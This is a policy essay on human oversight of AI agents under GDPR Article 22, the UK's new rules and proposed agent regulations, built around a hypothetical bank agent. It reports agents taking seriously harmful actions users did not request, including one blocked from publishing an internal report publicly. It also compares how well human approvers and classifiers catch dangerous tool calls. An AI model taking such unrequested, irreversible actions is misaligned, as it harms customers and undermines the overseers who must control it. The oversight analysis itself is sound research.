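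If people approve only risky calls, somebody has to decide which calls are risky. The agent could decide when to ask. Anthropic found in early 2026 that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, doubts that automated systems can reliably decide when to involve a person. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) explains that most can't judge their own limits accurately enough to hand over control when they should. A bank would be safer writing its own list of risky calls and treating the agent's questions as an extra check.

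A person watching an agent has little time to react. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, which is half the time the bank's agent took to complete its four actions.

### What users of coding agents do

Some of the best field evidence comes from programmers, who regularly approve agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. The company reads the 97% as a sign that many people click without looking, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rejections are ambiguous too, since users may turn down a sound plan because they want something else. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

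A controlled study gives firmer evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

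The human testers added very little to the classifier. They refused only 6 commands that it let through, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at stake or a bank employee whose name goes on the record. Careful professionals would probably catch more. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but it may also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach fifty requests.

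Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different work.

Many people avoid approving actions when they can. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

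In Anthropic's earlier study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

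People were also less involved in harder work. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public developer interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks.

### The cost of each arrangement

Suppose a bank's agents make 1,000 tool calls an hour, ten for each of 100 customers, and ten of these calls are harmful mistakes. The bank's list of risky actions covers 50 of the calls, including eight of the mistakes. The agents' plans reveal five of the mistakes, and the other five arise later. An employee who monitors the agents can look closely at 50 randomly chosen calls an hour, so on average she sees one mistake every two hours.

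Suppose also that it takes half a minute to review an ordinary call, two minutes to review a plan and three minutes to review a risky call, which requires opening the customer's file. The table compares two levels of attention. The "inattentive" column uses the testers' catch rates from Anthropic's study, which are 5% for people who review every call, since they would reach fifty requests within 25 minutes, and 17% for everyone else. The "careful" column assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes they see. All the other numbers are invented.

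| What the employee does | Reviews per hour | Staff hours per hour of agent work | Mistakes missed out of 10, inattentive | Mistakes missed out of 10, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every call | 1,000 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Approves every plan | 100 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Approves risky calls only | 50 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Monitors and can interrupt | 50 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

None of these arrangements works well with inattentive reviewers. The bank could employ eight people and catch only one mistake every two hours. With careful reviewers, approving every call catches the most mistakes, but approving only risky calls catches the most per staff hour, about 2.6 compared with 1.2 for approving plans and 1.0 for approving every call. Monitoring takes little staff time but catches almost no mistakes, because the employee never looks at 95% of the calls. She would catch more if software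 directed her to unusual ones.

The result for reviewing risky calls depends heavily on which calls are on the list. If the list covered only four of the ten mistakes, careful reviewers would miss 6.8 of the ten, which is worse than reviewing plans. Staying careful is also hard. In this example, an employee reviews 20 risky calls an hour, so she passes fifty after two and a half hours, with most of her shift left.

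A classifier that caught 89% of mistakes would miss about one of the ten and need no reviewers. But that rate is for clearly dangerous computer commands. Anthropic designed its classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case inside the company, it stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload had failed. A wrongful account freeze looks the same as a rightful one, so they can only be told apart by the facts of the case.

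A classifier also wouldn't take the bank outside Article 22, because a decision that one program proposes and another approves is still solely automated. A human check that catches few mistakes may therefore have more legal value than software that catches most of them, provided a court accepts the check as genuine. A sensible bank would use both. The software could block obvious dangers and reduce the number of requests, so that employees have enough time to look into the cases that depend on facts about the customer.

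### Reviewers bring their own preferences

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Walter (2023) made a similar argument about the AI Act while it was still a proposal, saying that human monitors should be used only in the kinds of cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

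*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money or keep it. The researchers trained models to predict how well people would do. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well.

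One group of professionals chose without AI. Another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They had tended to favour women when working without AI, but with the discriminatory model they tended to favour men and turned against Italian applicants. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

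Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have paid most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers resist advice that conflicts with their own preferences and accept advice that agrees with them. The data only partly support this, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much with AI as without it. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

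The professionals had to pick one of two people, whereas an employee who approves an agent's actions can accept whatever it proposes, which probably makes her more passive. The experiment also suggests that time and attention can't correct a bias she shares with the agent. If both are biased against certain surnames, she may study each file carefully and still approve the wrong freezes.

Other evidence is mixed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the article also mentions child-welfare professionals who did correct an algorithm's errors. For recruitment, Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

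### What regulators ask of a reviewer

Data protection authorities have tried to define when a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, emphasises what a person can add. An algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see that somebody had misplaced a comma. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on a day when she was at the dentist. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. A bank would therefore take a risk if its approval requests showed employees only the agent's own summary.

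The draft also warns that an exact score can make a reviewer doubt her own judgement. After an interview, she may think a candidate lacks leadership qualities but hesitate to say so because the algorithm gave him a 9. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires appropriate timing, manageable workloads and genuine authority to override, and asks organisations to monitor how often reviewers use that authority.

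The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete, though it is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance. It asks whether a reviewer's job description says she may override the system, and whether she can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, she should have a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks while she reviews, and breaks if the decisions are high-stakes or emotionally demanding. She should also see a plain-language summary of the system's logic or its reasons. For high-stakes decisions, such as the withdrawal of funds, the checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently.

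The EDPS also suggests regularly planting errors and recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. This would make a test much like Anthropic's experiment routine, and it may be the most useful item on the list because it produces a number. A bank could hardly call its reviewers' involvement meaningful if they caught 5% of planted errors, but if they caught 80%, it would have the kind of evidence that Uber couldn't give the Amsterdam court.

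Override rates are harder to interpret. The EDPS says that nobody should put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, so a good agent should have a low override rate. But the rate will also be low if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent when nearly everything is right. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch helps to distinguish a good agent from an inattentive reviewer.

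Dutch practice also suggests when a human should be involved. In October 2024, the authority advised on software that the tax and customs services use to select cases for checks. According to a government summary of the advice, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the services may select cases automatically without a specific statute under certain conditions. The conditions include using the result only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and allowing consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.

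A bank could divide its agent's work in the same way. The agent could flag a customer, read her records and send her questions by itself, but an employee would have to decide before the agent froze or cancelled anything. The bank would still have to check that its employees didn't follow the flag in almost every case, because if they did, the flag itself might count as a decision under SCHUFA.

### If the agent is more accurate than the reviewer

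Prior approval assumes that the reviewer improves the result. This may stop being true as agents get better. Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. She reduces the total number of errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and a human reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, she can overturn up to about 3.2% of its correct decisions before she adds more errors than she fixes. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A reviewer who improves results now could therefore make them worse once the agent improves, even if her own accuracy stays the same.

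The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for irreversible actions. Suppose the reviewer can only delay the cancellation of a transfer, while the bank holds the money. If a wrongful cancellation is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, she could delay about 60% of the correct cancellations before the harm outweighed the benefit, even if the agent's error rate were only 1%. Counting her own time would lower that figure. The objection is much stronger for routine actions, where a delay is about as bad as a mistake.

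Accuracy also depends on what information the human and the agent each have. An agent may assess the bank's files better than any employee and still make a less accurate decision than an employee who phones the customer and asks what the money is for. The employee's advantage may not last, since an agent could make the call itself.

A more accurate system can still be unlawful. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory hiring model was 91.3% accurate and the fair one 84.5%. The dataset was small, and the researchers warn that their method may overstate how well the models generalise. Even if the difference were real, an employer generally couldn't justify rejecting women by citing the model's higher accuracy.

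Min answers the objection differently, arguing that the case for the AI Act's kind of human oversight weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people. He thinks the case for privacy law's rules on automated decisions remains strong because those rules rest on self-determination. On this view, a person should have a say in how powerful institutions judge her, whether or not they judge her correctly. The same idea lay behind the Commission's 1990 proposal, which expressed concern about people's "data shadow".

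Self-determination explains why someone might object to a correct decision that she had no chance to influence, but it gives little support to approval by an employee. If a bank employee approves the freeze without contacting the customer, the customer has no more say than if the agent had acted alone. Self-determination is a better argument for warning her, hearing from her and letting her refuse automated treatment. It also supports letting her choose the agent if she trusts it more than the bank's staff.

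Article 22 doesn't follow the principle consistently either, since two of its three exceptions don't require the person to agree to the automated decision. Min also overstates the contrast with the AI Act, whose Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as to prevent errors.

For the house deposit, both arguments support asking the customer before the agent cancels anything. She knew what the transfer was for, and it was her money. Her approval wouldn't always be enough, because a thief with her phone would approve the transfer too, and some fraud victims insist that a payment is genuine. For a sum that large, the bank might still need an employee with enough time to call her and listen.

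## How would changes to GDPR Article 22 and the UK's new rules affect agents?

Recent reforms make it easier for companies to act without asking anyone, even when there is a good case for asking the customer first, such as before an agent cancels her house deposit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to EU digital laws. The EU institutions are still negotiating that change. The UK, which kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 with rules that allow most automated decisions. Those rules already apply to companies that use agents.

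### What happened to the Commission's proposal

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to serious decisions that are solely automated, with exceptions for contracts, statutes and explicit consent. The Commission would replace this right with a list of cases in which a company may make such decisions. The list matches today's exceptions, except that the contract case is wider. In the wording reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could then automate a decision even if an employee could have made it.

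The Commission's change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency drafts the compromises. In the first compromise, from February 2026, the change to the "architecture" of Article 22 appeared to be gone, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described the change as "no longer present".

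The Presidency's third compromise, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restores the right not to be subject to an automated decision but keeps the Commission's extra words in the contract exception. The Presidency also redrafted the accompanying recital but kept a sentence explaining that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. It therefore seems to have rejected the list of permissions and accepted the wider contract exception.

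The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo reports that ambassadors considered but did not adopt a text two weeks earlier, and that later changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a review of the burden on small companies (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). White reports that the mandate keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the Council rejected some of the Commission's ideas. The mandate's wording on Article 22 is unconfirmed. Reports that the Council dropped the proposed change to that article fit the February draft, but the May draft contradicts them, and neither draft shows what the ambassadors adopted in October.

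| Version | Starting point | May a company automate a contract decision that a human could take? |
|---|---|---|
| Present Article 22 | A right, which the CJEU treats as a prohibition | Only if there is no effective and less intrusive way, in the Working Party's view |
| Commission, November 2025 | Permission in three cases | Yes |
| Council Presidency, February 2026 | Present law, as EDRi read the draft | As at present |
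| Council Presidency, May 2026 | The right, with three exceptions | Apparently yes |
| Council mandate, October 2026 (14756/26) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Parliament had no position when the Council adopted its mandate. Cornelißen (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects one in February 2027. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. They published a joint draft report on 25 June. The report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

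That draft may still change a lot. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy for its *Ranking*. Rijo notes that it rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. EU leaders wanted a deal on all the omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but they will almost certainly miss that target for this one. Companies that deploy agents in the EU can expect the present Article 22 to apply for at least part of 2027.

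### A right or a list of permissions?

EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and so weaken a structural safeguard. The EU's data protection authorities raised the same point in a joint opinion in February and defended the prohibition in principle, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

Read literally, this half of the proposal changes little, because a company that may automate a decision only in three cases may not do so in any other. The new wording might help the bank's customer slightly, since nobody could argue that she has to invoke a right before the rule binds the bank. The CJEU had largely settled that question in SCHUFA, but a clear text is better because a later court could narrow the judgment.

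The objection is stronger when it isn't clear whether Article 22 applies. Courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the judges in SCHUFA read "decision" broadly to avoid a gap in people's protection. Agents raise many questions that no court has answered, such as whether twenty mild steps count as one harsh decision. A court could fairly easily extend a right to such cases, but it might hesitate to extend an Article that legislators had just reworded to say what companies may do.

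The first half of the change could matter more for agents than for credit scores, but its effect would depend on judges and is hard to predict. The May draft avoids most of this problem by restoring the right.

### What the wider contract exception would allow

The Commission says the changes to Article 22 are needed for legal certainty. Its best argument is that a human could make almost any decision, given enough time. If that possibility always ruled out automation, the contract exception would never apply, and the legislators can't have intended that.

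But the Working Party reads the present test as allowing a company to automate decisions that people can't realistically make, not decisions it would prefer not to pay people to make.

Suppose a bank's agent stops 5,000 card payments and 20 very large transfers a day (the numbers are invented). Today the bank can argue that its staff couldn't check 5,000 payments in time, but it would struggle to say this about 20 transfers, which one or two employees could review. Under the Commission's wording it wouldn't need to make that argument, because the availability of those employees would no longer count against automation. The proposal therefore makes the biggest difference when there are few decisions and a human could review each one properly, as is the case for many irreversible, high-stakes actions.

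Two limits would remain. The decision would still have to be necessary for entering into or performing the contract, so a bank couldn't use a customer's current-account contract to justify an agent's action merely because it was useful. Under the Commission's recital, a company with several equally effective automated methods should also choose the least intrusive one.

The second limit could be surprisingly useful for agents. Holding a transfer and cancelling it are both automated methods, so the bank should prefer the hold if it works as well against fraud, or explain why the bank could not have waited. But this expectation appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law and doesn't create a duty by itself. If legislators want agents to try the reversible option first, they should put that in the Article.

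EDRi expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This is most plausible for credit. A lender must decide on every application before signing a contract, so it can nearly always say that the decision is necessary. After the change, it would no longer have to show that automating the decision is necessary. The prediction is too pessimistic for platform workers, at least for account suspensions, because the Platform Work Directive separately requires a human to make those decisions.

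### Would the change make the law more certain?

The Commission has told member states that it wants the package to preserve the same standards for fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724* (2026), a note to ambassadors from June. That aim is hard to reconcile with the package's contract exception, which could let more decisions go ahead without a human. The note also records that many delegations complained about the lack of an impact assessment, especially for the changes to the GDPR. Such an assessment could have estimated how many more decisions companies would automate, and what share of those they could reverse.

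Industry groups support simplification and want it to go further. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the package in *Digital omnibus* (2026) but calls it "largely an administrative clean-up" that leaves the most important rules for AI businesses intact. AAVIT, a Czech association, wants clear, feasible rules that are consistent across laws. After the Council retreated from some of the GDPR changes, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the retreat a step in the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. These are general positions on the package, but companies have a fair point that they can't easily tell how much human review Article 22 requires.

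For agents, however, the Commission's wording would remove only one of several uncertainties. A bank would know that it doesn't have to explain why an employee didn't make the decision, but it still wouldn't know which of the agent's steps is the decision, or whether a safeguard must be available before the agent takes an irreversible action. None of the proposed versions of Article 22 mentions agents or irreversible actions.

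### Other changes that would affect agents

Less discussed parts of the package could affect agents as much as the new Article 22. The Commission proposed an article confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Cornelißen reports that the Council's mandate keeps it as "Article 88 bis". Operating an AI system includes running an agent, so a bank could cite the new article as a lawful basis for letting its agent read customers' records. The bank would still need an exception to Article 22 before the agent froze an account, because the new article wouldn't provide one.

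The Commission's proposal would let companies process sensitive data under certain conditions when they develop and operate AI. The May draft narrows this to data that is present incidentally, such as payments to a clinic that an agent might come across. But both drafts keep Article 22's separate limit on decisions based on sensitive data, so the bank could be allowed to have the information in its system and still break the law if the agent acted on it.

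Review after the fact could become harder too. The Commission would let a company refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The bank's customer would want the agent's records mainly to claim compensation for the house, which the bank might argue is such a purpose. The Presidency's drafts are better on this point because they require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, which should protect a person with a genuine claim for compensation. The Commission also thinks requests should be as specific as possible, but the customer can't specify tool calls she doesn't know the agent made.

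One addition in the May draft would strengthen protection before an agent acts. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. The Presidency would extend this duty to processors, to the extent it relates to their own obligations. Suppliers of agents are often processors, so a supplier might have to offer a setting that delays account freezes until someone approves them, and perhaps turn it on by default. The draft doesn't mention such a setting, and a supplier could argue that Article 22 concerns the bank's obligations, not its own. But a duty on suppliers makes sense for agents, because few of the suppliers' business customers can build such controls themselves.

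The package would also replace national lists of the kinds of processing that require a data protection impact assessment with a single EU list. Under the May draft, the European Data Protection Board would draw up the list within nine months of the law starting to apply and review it at least every three years. The Board could include processing by agents that act on people's accounts or contracts, without legislators having to amend Article 22. To do the assessment properly, a bank would have to consider what happens when its agent stops the wrong payment.

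### What the UK allows

Unlike the present EU rule, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies and public bodies to make solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a specific restriction applies. They don't need a contract, a statute or the person's explicit consent, though they still need one of the ordinary lawful bases for processing personal data.

Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This test applies fairly well to agents. For example, an employee who approves an account freeze after reading the agent's own assessment of the customer is relying mostly on a profile, so her involvement is less likely to count as meaningful.

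Article 22B contains the restrictions. A solely automated decision may not rest even partly on sensitive data unless one of two conditions is met:

- the person has explicitly consented to the processing of the data behind the decision, or
- the decision is necessary for a contract or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest.

For an agent, the word "partly" makes this limit quite strict. A bank has to know whether its agent based a decision even partly on a payment to a church or clinic, and it can't reliably rule that out from the agent's written reasoning. The safest solution is to remove such information before the agent reads the account, although a filter will miss some of it. UK law treats some fraud prevention as a substantial public interest, so a bank may sometimes satisfy the second condition, but it also has to show necessity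 or legal authority.

Article 22B also limits the use of "recognised legitimate interests", a new lawful basis that the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime. An organisation that relies on this basis doesn't have to weigh its own interests against the person's, but it can't use the basis for a solely automated significant decision. A bank that wants its agent to freeze accounts without human involvement therefore needs another basis. If it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it has to weigh its interests against the customer's.

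That weighing may be the most important protection a British customer has before an agent acts. A short hold on a suspicious payment will usually pass, while cancelling a large transfer is harder to justify. But the bank does the assessment itself, probably once for a whole class of payments, and perhaps nobody else will look at it until a customer complains. The bank could also choose another lawful basis, such as performing its contract with the customer, which requires it to show that the processing is necessary instead of weighing interests.

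Article 22C lists the safeguards. The organisation must have measures that:

- give the person information about significant automated decisions taken about her,
- let her make representations about them,
- let her obtain human intervention, and
- let her contest them.

The last three resemble the safeguards in the EU's Article 22(3). The first improves on its EU counterpart in one respect, because it requires that a person be given information about decisions actually taken about her. Under the GDPR she has to ask for an explanation of a particular decision, so she must already suspect something. The British rule would help most with actions she can't see, such as the rejection of a job application.

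The British safeguards are also more clearly designed for use after a decision has been made. Article 22C refers to decisions "taken" in relation to the person, and it sets no deadline for telling her about them. An organisation could give her a chance to respond before a decision takes effect, but the Article doesn't require this. Bygrave argues that she must be heard before the final decision. That argument is already uncertain in EU law and would be even harder to make in Britain.

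Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, change much of this by regulations that Parliament must approve. The regulations can specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a significant effect, and they can add safeguards. A minister could require a warning before an agent takes an irreversible action, or establish that approving an agent's plan doesn't count as meaningful involvement. That would be much quicker than passing a new Act. A minister could also use this power to declare that some decisions aren't significant, which would remove the safeguards from them.

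In its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025, the ICO undertook to update its guidance on automated decisions and to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Its report on agents isn't guidance. Ordinary guidance shows how the ICO interprets the law but doesn't bind the courts. A statutory code would carry more weight, because courts must take it into account where it is relevant. Neither can turn the safeguards in Article 22C into a general duty to get approval first.

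### The bank's customer under each version

The next table compares the four actions in the bank example. The middle column applies if the EU adopts the contract exception, in either the Commission's version or the Presidency's May draft.

| Action | EU today | EU with the wider contract exception | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the credit limit | Allowed if review by staff wouldn't be practical | Probably allowed | Allowed with safeguards |
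| Freezing the account | A short hold is easier to justify than a long freeze | Probably allowed | Allowed with safeguards |
| Cancelling the transfer | Hard to justify | Arguable, but a hold is less intrusive | Allowed with safeguards if the bank has a lawful basis |
| Reporting her to the fraud register | Contract exception fits poorly | No real change | Allowed with a lawful basis; safeguards apply if the effect is significant |

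The wider exception would help the bank most with the credit limit and the freeze, because the bank can argue that deciding how much to lend and whether to release money is part of performing its contracts with the customer. It could try the same argument for the transfer, since a bank has to decide whether to carry out each payment. But sending a report to other lenders isn't necessary to perform her contract, so the bank would still need a statute authorizing it or her explicit consent.

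If an agent judged someone who was neither a customer nor an applicant, that person would also keep their current protection, because the contract exception wouldn't apply under any of the EU versions. The British reform, by contrast, generally lets an organisation automate decisions about anyone once it has a lawful basis.

Both reforms would move protection from before the agent acts to afterwards, and the UK's goes further. Under the present EU rule, the bank has to justify not involving a human before it lets the agent cancel transfers. With the wider contract exception, it would have to justify much less, and the customer would depend more on her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. She already does in the UK, where the bank would have to tell her what the agent had done and let a person reconsider it. By then, however, the ninety seconds would have passed and the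 sale might have fallen through.

A bank that operates in both London and Dublin could run the same agent under two sets of rules, or build it once to satisfy the stricter one. If the bank held large transfers and asked the customer before making them, with an employee available to take her call, it would have a good case that it complies with every version of the law. It would also need less legal help to follow document 14756/26.

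## What rules have been proposed for agents in particular?

Academics, regulators, a US senator and a United Nations commission have proposed rules for AI agents, or for automated systems that act much like them, while the EU institutions negotiate over Article 22. Most are still ideas or voluntary guidance. Many would have someone step in earlier than existing law requires, while an agent is running or before it takes certain actions.

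### Supervising agents while they run

Reed and colleagues want regulators to stop relying on supervision after the event. Regulators usually study a breach to learn how to prevent the next one. This works poorly for agents, because an agent may not act the same way twice and can't reliably explain its actions. Under the proposal, reviewers would have live access to an agent's logs, test results and documentation, a clear route for escalating problems, and possibly the power to suspend the agent.

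Reviewers couldn't do this by hand, so Reed and colleagues expect AI systems to do most of the supervising. They draw on the Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. The review recommended that the FCA develop its own agent-based supervision system. This system would watch individual firms and look for problems across the sector, since many firms depend on the same models and cloud services.

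In the bank example, live supervision would mostly protect other people. The FCA's system would have had ninety seconds to detect that the cancellation was wrong, probably with no more information about the house than the bank's agent had. But if a false alert had led agents at several banks to freeze accounts, the FCA's system might have detected the pattern before anyone complained. The main drawback is that the regulator would need constant access to customers' payment records, and someone would have to check its AI for mistakes. If the regulator wrongly suspended a bank's fraud agent, customers would be exposed to thieves.

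Live access could also correct firms' incentive to monitor their AI too little. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring creates evidence a regulator can use against a firm, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance.

They also suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard for self-driving vehicles. A competent bank employee would probably have phoned the customer before cancelling such a large transfer, so the bank's agent would have failed this test. The standard is easy to understand, but banks wouldn't know exactly what it required until regulators or courts had heard evidence about what competent staff do.

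Reed and colleagues would also regulate the companies that supply the AI. British law already lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess their own resilience and take part in tests. These duties might keep the bank's agent running during an outage, but they wouldn't stop a working agent from cancelling the wrong transfer.

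In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, a working paper from April, Hacker and Holweg (2026) make six proposals, three on the AI Act and three on contract law. One would set minimum intervals for human review of autonomous agents in high-risk uses, specify how thorough the reviews must be, and require deployers to document the results. The bank's agent is probably not high-risk, and even a daily review would have found the mistake too late. An interval measured in actions, such as a review after every hundred account freezes, would suit agents better than one measured in days. The main drawback is paperwork, which may show only that the reviews took place.

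### Setting limits before an agent acts

Singapore's government launched a framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is voluntary guidance that incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

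The framework separates what an agent's tools allow it to do from how much the agent decides for itself. A company should limit the tools at the planning stage, taking into account whether the agent's actions are reversible. It should also set checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA, which wrote the framework, accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from approving every action to at most auditing actions afterwards.

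The bank's agent needed no approval to act, but under the framework the bank should have required it at least for the cancellation, which was high-stakes and irreversible. However, IMDA's examples of critical steps that need approval are deleting a database and *making* a payment above a set amount. A bank that followed these examples too literally might still let its agent cancel payments without approval, even though the customer lost her house because a payment was not made.

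IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers override an agent and how quickly they respond. An employee who approves an account freeze in two seconds can't have read the customer's file. The main drawback of the checkpoints is the staff time needed to review cases properly. They are also a weak protection for customers, who generally can't enforce voluntary guidance.

A company can place checkpoints sensibly only if it knows what its agent can do. Nannini and colleagues therefore consider the provider's basic task under existing EU law to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also discuss limiting an agent's permissions outside the language model, so that the limits don't depend on the model following its instructions.

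The bank's inventory would have listed "cancel transfer" as an action, and both the customer and the recipient as people affected. Someone might then have asked what happens when a house deposit doesn't arrive, and required confirmation before large cancellations. The main difficulty is keeping the inventory complete. IMDA describes agents that operate a computer and browser directly and can do anything a person could do with them. Nobody can list all of those actions, so a company that takes the inventory seriously may have to give its agent a few specific tools instead of direct control of a computer.

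Hacker and Holweg propose that EU legislation list transactions that no AI agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a fixed value, such as €1 million. Some countries already place such limits on human agents. In Germany, for example, someone with general authority to act for a business can't sell its land on that authority alone.

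This list would protect the business that uses the agent from ruinous commitments, whether the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. It would do little for the bank's customer, because cancelling her deposit didn't commit the bank to anything and the sum was probably below the threshold. But legislators could protect her in the same way, by listing actions that an agent may not take against a customer without approval. Any fixed threshold would still block some harmless transactions and let through some harmful ones.

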